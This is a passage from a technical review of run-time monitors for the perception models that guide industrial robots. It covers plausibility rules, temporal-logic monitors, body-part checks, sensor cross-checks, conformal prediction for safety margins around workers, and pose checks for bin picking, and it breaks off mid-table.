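A plausibility check compares the perception model's output with basic facts about the world, such as that people do not vanish in the middle of a room and that a hand always belongs to somebody. Engineers can write one without collecting examples of past errors or looking inside the network, but it works only for the errors they thought to describe.

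### Speed and size

Some physical rules limit how fast things can move. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, 2026) describes a detector that should stop a robot arm for a worker but not for a driverless vehicle. The detector's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work, puts walking speed at no more than 1.6 m/s. At ten frames a second, a person then moves at most 16 cm between frames, so a detection that jumps two metres must be wrong. Smaller jumps are harder to judge because depth estimates are imprecise. Bricher and Müller found depth errors of 15 to 40 cm, and two successive estimates can err in opposite directions, so the rule has to tolerate jumps of 0.46 to 0.96 m.

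Other rules concern size. For a camera that looks at people from the side:

height in the image = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.75 m tall appears 350 pixels high at 5 m. If the depth reading for a 350-pixel rectangle is 10 m, the person would have to be 3.5 m tall, so either the rectangle or the depth is wrong. A lower limit on height is less useful, because a worker kneeling behind a pallet may show only 60 cm of body. A rule that deleted undersized rectangles would remove the people who are hardest to see. Near a robot, the monitor should therefore raise an alarm when a detection breaks a rule, but keep the detection.

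### A rule in signal temporal logic

A rule that detected people must not vanish needs an exception for people who walk out of view. Engineers can write the rule and its exception in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how measured values change over time. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, present a tool that turns STL rules into monitors. They recommend rules about the past because a monitor can evaluate them as soon as a frame arrives. To evaluate a rule about the future, the monitor has to wait for later frames.

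Suppose a camera delivers ten frames a second. Let s_all be the highest score of any person the network reports in a frame, or 0 if it reports nobody. Let s_in be the same, but only for people at least 0.5 m inside the edge of the view. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.48 m in 0.3 s, so a person that far inside cannot leave the view in that time. The rule is:

O[0.1, 0.3] (s_in > 0.8) → (s_all > 0.5)

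O means "once" and the arrow means "implies". If the network reported a person well inside the view with a score above 0.8 at any time between 0.1 and 0.3 s ago, it must report a person now with a score above 0.5.

STL also gives each frame a number called robustness, which is positive if the frame satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. For this rule:

robustness = the larger of (0.8 − highest s_in in the previous three frames) and (s_all now − 0.5)

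In the following invented sequence, a worker stands in the middle of the view the whole time, so s_in and s_all are equal. The score starts at 0.92, and the network stops detecting the worker at 0.3 s.

| Time | Score now | Highest of previous three | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.40 | pass |
| 0.2 s | 0.62 | 0.92 | +0.12 | pass |
| 0.3 s | 0 | 0.92 | −0.12 | alarm |
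| 0.4 s | 0 | 0.90 | −0.10 | alarm |
| 0.5 s | 0 | 0.62 | +0.18 | pass |
| 0.6 s | 0 | 0 | +0.80 | pass |

The monitor raises the alarm in the first frame where the network misses the worker, but the alarm stops 0.2 s later, while the worker is still standing there. By 0.6 s the robustness is higher than it was when the network detected the worker. A longer window would not help much. A person can walk 4.8 m in 3 s, and the camera in the UR3 cell covers a floor area only 4.2 m wide, so anybody in it could have left by then. The alarm should instead stay on until something confirms that the worker has gone.

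The rule also fails if there are two workers, because the one who is still visible satisfies it for both. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) explains that STL works with a fixed set of signals, whereas the number of objects changes from frame to frame. It uses an extension of STL that follows each tracked object by its ID number. One rule requires every object that is away from the image's edges and has a score above 0.8 to have been in the previous frame with a score above 0.7. Another requires an object's rectangles in successive frames to overlap by more than 30%. In a road-traffic simulation, checking the first rule took 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and about half a millisecond with ten. The team measured only the running time, not how many errors the rules caught.

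Their first rule would be of limited use in a robot cell. It checks only the objects in the current frame, so if a worker disappears from the detections, it raises no alarm until the worker reappears. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) includes a rule that every object in a frame must also appear in the next two frames, if these follow within a second. This rule would reveal the loss straight away, although it too needs an exception for people who walk out of view.

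None of these rules can help a worker whom the network has never detected, because there is no earlier detection to compare with.

### Body parts without a body

A check within a single frame can find people who have no track. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023), also from Fraunhofer IKS, describes a self-monitor that looks for body parts, because an arm or a foot may still be recognisable when the detector misses the person. It looks for eight kinds of part: head, torso, upper arms, lower arms, hands, upper legs, lower legs and feet. If a part lies outside every person's rectangle, the monitor reports a missed person. If a person's rectangle contains no parts, it reports a false detection. A threshold sets how much of a part must lie inside a rectangle, so a threshold of 0.5 requires at least 800 pixels of a 1,600-pixel hand.

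The team built one version with a separate network for body parts and another with a single network trained to detect both people and parts. For comparison, they also used a second person detector as the monitor. They trained all the networks on 13,483 photographs with labelled body parts, then tested three detector designs on 11,691 photographs from COCO and 2,971 from Pascal VOC, another public collection. The table gives the COCO results for Cascade R-CNN, the design with the largest improvement.

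| Monitor | Missed people found | False reports | Difference | Images with a missed person that raised an alarm | Other images that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person detector | 138 | 19 | 119 | 3% | 0.3% |
| Separate part detector | 1,768 | 689 | 1,079 | 42% | 5.6% |
| One network for people and parts | 2,477 | 833 | 1,644 | 52% | 6.2% |

Schwaiger and colleagues summarise their results as a reduction in missed people by a factor of up to 9. This factor is the ratio of two monitors' scores, 1,079 and 119, where each score is the number of missed people the monitor found minus the number of false reports it made. It does not mean that the system missed a ninth as many people, since the separate part detector raised no alarm on 58% of the images in which someone was missed. With the other two designs, the factors on COCO were 6.2 and 2.5. The score also gives a false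 report the same weight as a missed person, which would make little sense next to a robot.

However, the separate part detector made 36 times as many false reports as the second person detector, and it raised an alarm on one in 18 of the images where nobody was missed. In a factory, a glove on a bench or overalls on a hook could presumably keep such an alarm going all day. The check for false detections was even weaker. With Cascade R-CNN, it correctly flagged 105 false detections but also flagged 93 real people, so a robot should not ignore a detection because of this check.

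All three detectors were also poor at finding people in COCO photographs, missing someone in roughly three out of ten images. A better detector would miss fewer people, but those misses would probably be harder for the monitor to catch.

Detecting body parts may be most useful when clothing is unfamiliar. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that detecting faces could then work better than detecting whole bodies, because a face looks much the same in summer and winter. A body check can also be learned instead of written by hand. Gupta (2020), in *Learning-based online monitoring for robust robotic perception*, trained a network to flag wrong estimates of a person's pose and shape, and the network outperformed several hand-built models. But it checks only people the detector has already found.

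Later work has not established how well the part-based monitor would perform in a factory. Zimmermann and colleagues present KGFP as the first method aimed specifically at missed people, although the part-based monitor had the same aim three years earlier, and they did not compare the two. Fraunhofer IKS now offers the monitor for industrial workspaces and has also made body-part detection part of a larger "Safety Net". *Person and Object Detection* describes the Safety Net as combining body-part detection with depth and motion analysis, OOD detection and several cameras, but gives no test results.

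### Parts on a conveyor

Production lines repeat the same movements, so a monitor can learn a much stricter rule from data. *Robust Detection of Objects under Periodic Motion with Gaussian Process Filtering* (Guerin, Canuto and Goncalves, 2020) considers a fixed camera above a conveyor with evenly spaced parts. Every part takes the same path through the image, one cycle after the part before it.

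The detector first runs for about five cycles while the system records the centre (x, y) and time t of each detection. A clustering algorithm finds the gaps between parts, which give the period T. The system then replaces each time with its remainder after division by T, which overlays all the cycles, and discards detections with few neighbours. It fits the rest with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with every prediction. For any position in the image, the model predicts the time t̂ in the cycle when a part should be there, with standard deviation σ̂. The uncertainty is small along the parts' path and grows with distance from it.

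A new detection must pass two tests:

- right place: σ̂ < σ_max
- right time: |t̂ − t′| < σ_max

Here t′ is the current time in the cycle and σ_max is the largest uncertainty among the training points. Suppose T is 8 s and σ_max is 0.2 s. The detector reports a part 83 s after the start, which is 3 s into a cycle. If the model predicts 2.9 s for that position with an uncertainty of 0.1 s, the monitor accepts the detection. It would reject a detection in the same position at 85 s, because that is 5 s into the cycle.

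The team tested the method only in simulation, with four detectors of varying quality and three paths. The best detector's highest F1 score rose from 0.902 to at least 0.983. The weakest detector's score rose from 0.714 to at least 0.943 when a person removed the false detections from the recorded training cycles. When software did the cleaning, there were too many false detections for it to find the period, and the score fell to about 0.5.

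The filter can only remove detections, so it never recovers a missed part directly. However, engineers can lower the detector's score threshold to find more parts, then use the filter to remove most of the additional false detections. The filter assumes that the conveyor runs on schedule. After an unplanned stop, it would reject correct detections until its clock was reset. It should not be applied to detections of people, because a fitter leaning over the conveyor would not match the expected positions and times, and the filter would remove the detection.

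### An overhead camera for robot and operator

A rule about people can refer to their position relative to the robot. Wang, Wang and colleagues take this approach in *Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance on collaborative robots published by the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems. These robots are built to work beside people. In the demonstration, one camera films the cell from above. Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines and classifies objects, learned to recognise the operator and the robot from 24,021 images, half of them simulated.

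The rule compares the rectangles around the two. It classes the situation as safe if they do not overlap, potentially dangerous if they overlap by up to 10 pixels, and dangerous if they overlap by more. Since the camera's calibration is never exact, the team repeated it five times and found a spread of 5 cm. They suggest enlarging the rectangles by 5, 10 or 15 cm, for 68%, 95% or 99.7% confidence in the position of a corner.

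Like the obstacle network of Kim and colleagues, this is a perception model without a run-time monitor. If it misses the operator, there is no overlap and the cell counts as safe. The guidance makes such misses more likely by discarding every detection with a score below 80%. Wang and colleagues expect the following frames to make up for a detection lost in a single image. The rule also ignores speed. Two rectangles can be a few centimetres apart without overlapping, whereas the separation formula gave 1.09 m for a person and robot approaching each other at 2.6 m/s. The guidance says that the approach is not certified for industrial use and should not be a robot's only safety system.

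If the network recognises the robot, a monitor can also check its output against the arm's known position, although Wang and colleagues do not propose this. The robot's controller reads the angle of every joint, so it can calculate where the arm should appear in the image. If the network detects the arm somewhere else, or does not detect it at all, the camera may have moved or the lens may be dirty. The check covers only the arm, because that is the one object in the cell whose true position is known in every frame, so passing it does not prove that the network has found the operator.

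### Comparing two sensors

A second sensor can reveal a person whom the camera's neural network has never detected. With a LiDAR, the monitor projects the laser points into the camera image, removes those that belong to the floor and the fixed machines, and looks for clusters where the network reports nothing. Such a cluster means that either the network has missed an object or the LiDAR has detected one that does not exist. However, the check still passes if the network detects a worker but labels them as a carton.

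A depth camera can serve as the second sensor, but it often sits in the same housing as the colour camera and has the same view. A second colour camera on the opposite wall can see behind a pallet that blocks the first, though bad light may affect both.

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, give exact tests for such comparisons, which they developed for road vehicles. Each test covers only the area that both sensors can see:

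- Missed or false object: the test fails if the two sensors report different numbers of objects.
- Wrong position: the test pairs up the closest objects and fails if any pair is 2.5 m or more apart.
- Wrong class: the test fails if two paired objects have different classes.

A robot cell would need a much smaller distance limit than 2.5 m. Suppose the camera network misses a worker and falsely detects a person 2 m from the worker. The LiDAR and the camera then each report one object, the two are less than 2.5 m apart, and the first two tests pass. But the limit cannot be too small, because the sensors rarely measure at the same instant. If their measurements are 50 ms apart, a walking person moves 8 cm in between.

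### Finding the module at fault

When two outputs disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. Antonante and colleagues combine several tests in a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the faults that could make it fail. The monitor looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the failed tests.

Their simplest example has three modules: a LiDAR detector, a camera detector and a fusion module that merges the two lists of objects. Let L, C and F be 1 if the respective module's output is wrong and 0 if it is right. One test compares LiDAR with camera and another compares camera with fusion. If both fail, the monitor solves:

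minimise L + C + F, subject to L + C ≥ 1 and C + F ≥ 1

The smallest solution is C = 1 with the other two at 0, so the camera is at fault. Faults in both the LiDAR and the fusion module would also explain the failures, but that takes two faults instead of one. Adding a third test, between LiDAR and fusion, gives these results:

| Tests that fail | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|
| LiDAR–camera and camera–fusion | camera |
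| LiDAR–camera and LiDAR–fusion | LiDAR |
| camera–fusion and LiDAR–fusion | fusion |
| all three | any two of the modules |
| none | no fault |

A graph of tests between outputs can identify only a limited number of faults with certainty. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) studied this limit in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*. With three outputs and a test between each pair, the graph can identify at most one fault with certainty.

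This restriction is serious in a robot cell. Suppose the camera network misses a worker whom the LiDAR detects, and the fusion module adopts the camera network's result. The LiDAR output conflicts with the other two, which match. The explanation that assumes the fewest faults is a faulty LiDAR, but the LiDAR is the only module that is right. The guarantee does not apply because two outputs are wrong. A robot that responded by ignoring the LiDAR would lose its only evidence of the worker.

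Antonante and colleagues also have a version that learns probabilities from recorded faults. If the camera has missed people far more often than the LiDAR has reported things that were not there, this version can identify the camera as more likely to be at fault. It can also take into account that camera errors tend to carry over into the fused output. Identifying the faulty module is not necessary for deciding to stop the robot, because any disagreement about a person nearby is reason enough. It matters more afterwards, when somebody has to repair the module.

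The team tested the method in a simulator on Apollo, an open-source driving system. The graph had 18 tests between the outputs of the LiDAR, camera, radar and fusion modules. The calculation typically took less than 5 ms, and in realistic scenarios the alarm came early enough to stop the vehicle before an accident. Linking the tests across successive moments improved the results slightly.

### Shared blind spots

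If every sensor misses the worker, the outputs agree and all the tests pass. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers making the same mistake because they were trained on similar data. Such shared mistakes can be common. In the Fraunhofer IKS tests, the second person detector was trained on the same photographs as the first. Depending on the design, it raised an alarm on only 3% to 20% of the COCO images in which the first had missed someone.

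*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) lists design principles agreed by a group of large industrial companies, including that a monitor should have no dangerous failure mode in common with the function it monitors. This is hard to achieve fully. For example, a camera and a LiDAR on the same post can't detect a worker hidden behind the same pallet. Mounting them in opposite corners solves that problem, but thick dust or welding smoke can still degrade both. Engineers calculate how much such common causes raise the probability of an accident as part of the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. Before that, they can test each condition in the operational design domain to see whether it affects both sensors. In conditions that do, agreement between the sensors is weak evidence that the floor is empty, and the robot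 needs protection that depends on neither sensor.

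## Can a monitor put a guaranteed bound on where a person is?

Most of the monitors described so far decide whether to accept a detection. Another approach is to keep the detection and calculate how far off it could be, so that the robot can stay clear of every place where the person might be. The separation formula includes an allowance, Z_d, for uncertainty about the person's position. A fixed allowance is hard to choose, because a network's error has no known maximum, and an allowance that suits a worker in clear view may be too small for one half hidden behind a pallet. Conformal prediction calculates the allowance from measured errors and gives a probability that it is large enough.

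### From past errors to a radius

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction. It needs calibration data that the network did not see in training. For a network that locates people, engineers could record people whose true positions they know from a motion-tracking system, run the network on the recordings and measure the distance between each estimate and the truth. They then sort these errors and choose the share of misses, α, that they will accept. With n errors, the radius is the k-th smallest error:

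k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Suppose the nine calibration errors are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 13 and 31 cm, and α is 20%. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-smallest error is 13 cm. In operation, the system draws a circle with a radius of 13 cm around every estimated position, and the person is inside it with at least 80% probability.

The proof comes from ranking the next error together with the nine old ones. If nothing sets the next error apart from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. It exceeds 13 cm only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a two in ten chance. The proof requires no assumptions about the network or the shape of the error distribution, so it also holds for a bad network, though the circle will be bigger.

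Higher probabilities require more data. At 90%, k is 9 and the radius jumps to 31 cm. At 95%, k is 10, but there are only nine errors, so no finite radius can be guaranteed. A finite radius at 99.99% requires at least 9,999 calibration errors. With exactly 9,999, the radius is the largest error in the set.

The radius can also vary from frame to frame. Many networks estimate their own uncertainty, u. Engineers can divide each calibration error by its u, take the k-th smallest ratio as q, and use q × u as the radius. With q = 3, a worker in clear view with u = 4 cm gets a radius of 12 cm, and a half-hidden worker with u = 15 cm gets 45 cm. If the network's estimates of u are all too small, a larger q compensates.

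However, the probability is only an average. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups of people, one with 90% of the cases and the other with 10%. If the sets always contain the truth for the first group and never for the second, coverage is still 90%. In a factory, the first group might be people walking and the second people kneeling. Engineers can calibrate each group separately if they think of the group and have data for it. Coverage also depends on which calibration data they collect. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the true coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

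### What breaks the guarantee

The condition "if nothing sets the new error apart" is an assumption called exchangeability. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines data as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Independent recordings made under the same conditions satisfy this assumption, but data from a robot cell often don't.

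Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. At 25 frames a second, 10,000 frames cover less than seven minutes and may contain only a few hundred distinct movements. *CRISP* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a whole movement sequence as one calibration case, which allows any dependence between the frames inside it. With a target of 90%, its regions contained the entire future movement in 90.3% of sequences from Human3.6M, a public dataset of people performing everyday actions, and in 89.9% from CHICO, a dataset of 20 operators doing assembly-line work beside a robot. On Human3.6M, though, the calibration and test sequences came from the same person, and a plant has no such data for a new worker.

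Conditions can also change after calibration. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that coverage held on test images that resembled the calibration data but failed when the mix of diagnoses changed. The same could happen in a plant if workers at a station started to spend more time bending and reaching. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, reduce the loss of coverage from gradual drift by giving more weight to some errors, such as recent ones. To use this method, a plant would need a steady supply of recent errors, and measuring those errors requires knowing people's true positions.

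*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that updating the safety margins changes how the controlled machines behave, which can change the later data and invalidate the guarantee. For example, if smaller margins let an arm work closer to people, those people may move differently from the people in the calibration recordings. *SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) uses conformal prediction for human movement and states that when data depend on time or conditions shift, the result is an empirical calibration, not an unconditional guarantee.

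### SARA shield

A radius protects nobody unless the robot's controller acts on it. SARA shield, developed at the Technical University of Munich, is control software that checks each movement before the arm makes it. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe the cycle:

1. The shield takes the next short step of the intended movement and adds a braking manoeuvre that would bring the arm to a full stop along the same path.
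2. It calculates all the space the arm could sweep through until it is at rest.
3. It calculates all the space each part of the person's body could reach in the same time.
4. If the two do not overlap, the arm makes the step. If they do, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre that the shield approved in an earlier cycle.

The arm starts at rest, and every step it takes comes with an approved way to stop. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) explains, for an earlier version, that this is why safety carries over from each cycle to the next indefinitely.

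The overlap check lets the robot do far more work than a fixed stop zone does. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks in the robot's workspace, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and then simulated how the arm would react. An arm that stopped whenever any body part came within 1.17 m of its base completed 6.8% of the movement of an arm with no protection, while an arm using the overlap check completed 59.2%.

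Another version of the shield completed 92.6%, because it allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. The energy limit depends on whether the arm could clamp the body part against something or the body part is free to move away. For a hand struck by a sharp edge, the limit is 0.02 joules if the hand could be clamped and 0.375 joules if it is free. In collision tests with a force sensor and a pendulum, no measurement exceeded the limits.

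All of this assumes that the error in the measured body position has a known maximum. Thumm and colleagues satisfied this assumption with a motion-tracking system, which is practical in a laboratory but much less so on a factory floor.

### Spheres around thirteen joints

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), Jakob Thumm, Marian Frei, Tianle Ni, Matthias Althoff and Marco Pavone replace the motion tracking with cameras and the maximum error with conformal prediction.

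Two cameras film the worker. In each image, a network called YOLO26 locates 13 joints and estimates how uncertain each position is. Triangulation combines the two views into positions in the room and propagates the uncertainty to them. A second network takes the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds at 25 frames a second, and predicts the next ten, up to 0.4 s ahead.

The team then calibrates a sphere for every joint at every predicted step, 130 in all. The conformal score is the distance between the true and predicted positions, divided by the predicted standard deviation in the direction of greatest uncertainty. The target coverage is 99.99% for each sphere. To cover the limbs, the system joins neighbouring spheres into capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, and adds the thickness of the limb. SARA shield uses these capsules in step 3 of its cycle. Between predicted steps and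 after the last one, the spheres grow at 2 m/s, the top human speed assumed in the ISO 13855 standard. The study uses only the stricter version of the shield, which allows no overlap.

The high coverage target matters because regions with 90% coverage still missed about a third of collisions in one test. Wei and colleagues used these regions as a collision warning on recordings of two CHICO operators, some of which ended in a collision. The system warned if a predicted limb came within 20 cm of the robot arm, or if at least a fifth of a wrist's region overlapped the danger zone. Adding the regions raised the share of collisions it caught from 47% to 68%, but lowered the share of warnings that were correct from 82% to 65%.

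### When the monitor rejects a frame

The spheres are reliable only for inputs like the calibration data, so the team added two OOD monitors, one for the camera image and one for the sequence of poses. Both use a score from Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*. It builds on the fact that training fixes some combinations of a network's weights firmly, because changing them would spoil the answers on the training data, and leaves others almost free. For a new input, the monitor calculates the gradient J, which describes how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. The score is the part of J that lies in the free directions:

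score = |J|² − |part of J in the fixed directions|²

If the score is high, small changes to the weights could alter the answer for this input while leaving the training answers almost the same, so the training data did not firmly determine the answer. Miani and colleagues compress the list of fixed directions because the full list would take too much memory for a large network.

The team set the thresholds so that each monitor rejects about 10% of ordinary inputs. Stopping the robot at every rejection would be disruptive, because the motion network needs 50 valid poses in a row. If the monitor rejected 5% of frames independently, 92.3% of 50-pose histories would contain at least one rejected frame. The system therefore replaces each rejected pose with the one it earlier predicted for that moment. It accepts a new motion prediction only if the motion monitor raises no alarm and the last three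 poces came from real images. Otherwise it keeps using the previous prediction, which runs out after 0.4 s.

Rejected frames were clustered in the test recordings, so the benefit was smaller than one would expect from the 92.3% figure. The replacement cut the share of invalid histories from 16.6% to 12.6%, a relative reduction of 24%, and raised the average position error by 1.9%. The system still accepted a new motion prediction in only about three-quarters of the steps. In the rest it reused an older one, and the team acknowledges that the conformal guarantee was not calibrated on reused predictions.

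### Results on Human3.6M

The team trained its networks on five people from Human3.6M, calibrated the spheres on half of a sixth person's recordings and tested them on a seventh person. In the comparison model, a calibrated sphere around each joint's current position grows at 2 m/s in every direction, as assumed in ISO 13855. The table also includes a variant calibrated on the largest of the 130 scores in each prediction, so that all the spheres contain their joints at once with 99.99% probability. A second variant is uncalibrated and based on the assumption that the errors follow a normal distribution. The radii are calculated from the reported volumes, and the last column comes from simulated encounters with a robot.

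| Spheres | Joint positions missed, per million | Median volume | Median radius | Radius at 95th percentile | Dangerous cases in 265 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 speed limit | 5 | 0.686 m³ | 0.55 m | 0.92 m | 0 |
| Conformal, all spheres together | 1 | 0.413 m³ | 0.46 m | 1.15 m | 0 |
| Conformal, each sphere separately (main method) | 160 | 0.090 m³ | 0.28 m | 0.54 m | 4 |
| Normal distribution, no calibration | 6,800 | 0.011 m³ | 0.14 m | 0.35 m | 24,722 |

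The main method's spheres have a median volume 7.6 times smaller than that of the ISO 13855 model. For a robot, the radius matters more than the volume, and it falls by about half, from 55 to 28 cm, which is still useful for an arm that works close to people.

The last row shows why calibration is necessary. The uncalibrated spheres would have missed 100 positions per million if the errors had followed a normal distribution, but they missed 68 times as many. Calibration roughly doubled the radius. The motion network is fairly ordinary, with an average error of 6.9 cm at 0.4 s, compared with 8.8 cm for assuming that the person stays still. Most of the 28 cm is there to cover rare large errors.

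The main method missed 160 positions per million, above the target of 100. This could be chance, since a threshold set from 9,999 independent errors would give a miss rate at least this high about one time in five. It could also be a first sign that the calibration person and the test person move differently.

### Rebuilding the failure rate

The paper's most striking claim is a PFH_D of no more than 9.5 in 10 million, with 99.999% confidence, which is just inside the range for PL d. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

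PFH_D ≤ checks per hour × probability of a prediction failure × probability that such a failure is dangerous

The shield runs a check every 4 ms, or 900,000 an hour. A prediction fails when at least one of the 130 true joint positions lies outside its sphere. The test recordings contained 436 such failures, and the team derived an upper limit of 0.0130 for their probability. This limit accounts for the strong dependence between successive predictions, which share 49 of their 50 input poses.

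To find out how often a failure is dangerous, the team replayed the failed predictions in simulation, with the person at random positions and angles around an arm doing pick-and-place work. A case counted as dangerous if the arm touched the person during a movement that the shield had approved. This happened in 4 of 265 billion placements. With only four events the true rate could be a good deal higher than the observed one, so the team used an upper limit here too. At the required confidence, four observed cases are compatible with an expected number of up to about 21.5, and 21.5 ÷ 265 billion is 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. The product is:

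900,000 × 0.0130 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ = 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

So the arithmetic is correct, but the result only narrowly meets PL d. With five dangerous cases instead of four, the same calculation gives about 10.3 in 10 million, which is outside PL d. The variant that calibrates all the spheres together has a much wider margin, with a bound of 1.9 in 100 million, fifty times lower. However, its median radius is only 9 cm smaller than that of the ISO 13855 model, and its largest spheres are bigger.

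### The test behind the number

The bound applies to the test distribution, in which the simulated person is seldom near the robot. The team placed the person anywhere within 10 m, so the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. A worker who shares a bench with an arm could easily be there for 30 minutes of each hour. If the danger grows in proportion, the bound rises to about 12 in a million, which is about twelve times the upper limit for PL d.

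The 265 billion placements are also less evidence than they seem, because they replay the same few hundred failures about 600 million times each, and all of these failures come from one person. More placements would show more precisely how dangerous these failures are, but could not show how the system fails with somebody taller, slower or in a hooded suit, and the 99.999% confidence does not account for that uncertainty.

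The test movements were also not factory work. Human3.6M contains actions such as walking, eating, phoning and sitting down, with no robot in the room. The team removed all test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 m/s, because the ISO 13855 model assumes that people never exceed that speed. A worker who stumbles or grabs at a falling part may well exceed it, and such movements are presumably among the hardest to predict.

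The OOD monitors contributed almost nothing to the result. They removed 2 of the 436 prediction failures, whereas rejecting one input in ten at random would have removed about 44. The PFH_D bound was marginally lower without them, at 9.48 instead of 9.50 in 10 million. The image monitor had an AUROC of 0.998, but the unusual images in that test came from a tiger-pose dataset, so it only had to distinguish people from tigers. The motion monitor reached 0.986 on pose sequences in scrambled order. These tests suggest that the monitors would detect a grossly wrong input. But the 436 failures happened on ordinary recordings of a person, where how unusual an input looks is a poor guide to error, as Guérin and colleagues argued. The image monitor also checks only the first of the two cameras, so it could miss dirt on the other lens.

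The monitors are also slow. On a powerful graphics card, they take about 45 of the 66 ms that the system needs per cycle, while a new frame arrives every 40 ms. If the steps run one after another, the system cannot process every frame. Without the monitors, it would need about 20 ms and could keep up. By the separation formula, a 45 ms delay at an approach speed of 2.6 m/s adds 12 cm to the required separation distance, almost half of the 27 cm that the smaller spheres remove.

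Hossain and colleagues obtain a warning signal with much less computation, from the last layer of the motion network during the same run that produces the prediction. On Human3.6M, the 10% of predictions with the highest signal had 1.79 times the average error. This connects the signal to actual errors, which the tiger test does not do, but Hossain and colleagues offer no guarantee for any alarm threshold based on it.

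The method assumes that exactly one person is always in view. If the network finds nobody, the system treats the frame as out-of-distribution, which is a sensible response to a missed detection. If two people are present and the network finds only one, the spheres surround that person and the shield treats the rest of the cell as empty. The conformal guarantee covers only the position of a person the network is following, not whether the network has missed somebody else. The team leaves people entering and leaving the workspace to future work.

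The team also ran the system on a real Franka Emika arm, which stopped every time before the operator could reach it. That set-up measured depth with a single depth camera instead of triangulating between two cameras, so the Human3.6M figures do not directly apply to it.

The paper calls its bound "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d. ISO 13849-1 also sets requirements for hardware architecture, fault detection, common-cause failures and software. The system has a single hardware channel, so nothing takes over if a camera or the computer fails. The paper states that the system therefore cannot meet a fault-tolerant architecture category on its own.

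## How are the models that guide grasping and assembly monitored?

To pick a part out of a bin, a robot needs the part's pose (its position and orientation), which a network usually estimates from a camera or depth image. If the estimate is wrong, the gripper may close on nothing, hit a neighbouring part, or hold the part so badly that it slips out on the way. *Towards a Modular Bin-picking Framework for Handling Object Pose Uncertainties* (Hagelskjær, 2026) lists damaged objects, damaged robots and defective products among the possible results. People can also get hurt if a heavy part falls or if somebody has to enter the cell to clear a fault; the technician killed in Goseong had gone to his machine to check whether it was working.

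### Checking an estimated pose

A pose is easier to check than a detection of a person, because the plant usually has an exact computer model of each part. The monitor can place this model at the estimated pose, render it (calculate how it would look to the camera) and compare the result with the real image. *A Correct-and-Certify Approach to Self-Supervise Object Pose Estimators via Ensemble Self-Training* (2023) does this with silhouettes. In essence, it measures:

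match = area of (M ∩ R) ÷ area of M

M is the region of the image that a network has marked as the part, and R is the silhouette of the rendered model. If M has 4,000 pixels and 3,800 of them lie inside R, the match is 95%. Because the monitor divides by M alone, the hidden area of a part half buried under others doesn't lower the match, so the part can still pass. But a silhouette that is too large also passes, for example when the pose estimate puts the part too close to the camera.

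Depth data can reveal that error. *Certifiable 3D Object Pose Estimation* (2022) requires every measured point on the part to lie close to the surface of the model in its estimated pose. A few visible points would fit many poses, so a second test checks whether the points cover enough of the part to determine the pose.

*Pickalo* (Tarsi, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2026) describes a bin-picking system that checks poses with a depth rule, which takes much less computation. The centre of a solid part normally lies behind the surface that the camera sees, so the system rejects any pose that puts the centre in front of that surface. The paper explains the rule clearly but prints the inequality the wrong way round, which would reject correct poses. The wrong poses typically occurred with buried parts, when the pose estimator mistook the sides of neighbouring parts for the sides of the target.

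Rendering may not be worth the extra computation. *Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency* (Chan, 2026) studies a pose estimator that finds a set of known points on the object, such as its corners, and then calculates the pose that fits them best. The monitor uses the estimated pose to project the points back into the image and measures how far each one lands from where the network found it. It also uses the network's confidence in each point and the distances between points. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, turns these numbers into a probability that the pose is wrong. A fuller version of the monitor adds a rendered image and a silhouette comparison.

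Chan tested the monitor on 1,214 photographs of eight small objects, including a toy duck, a drill and a hole punch, that partly hide one another. Chan trained the classifier on a fifth of the photographs and tested it on the rest, doing this five times with a different fifth each time. One test counted a pose as wrong if its rotation was off by more than 5°, and another used 10°. If a part 10 cm long is held at one end, rotation errors of 5° and 10° move the other end by about 9 and 17 mm.

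| Signals used by the monitor | AUROC, 5° limit | AUROC, 10° limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence of any point | 0.663 | 0.796 |
| Conformal regions around the points | 0.712 | 0.819 |
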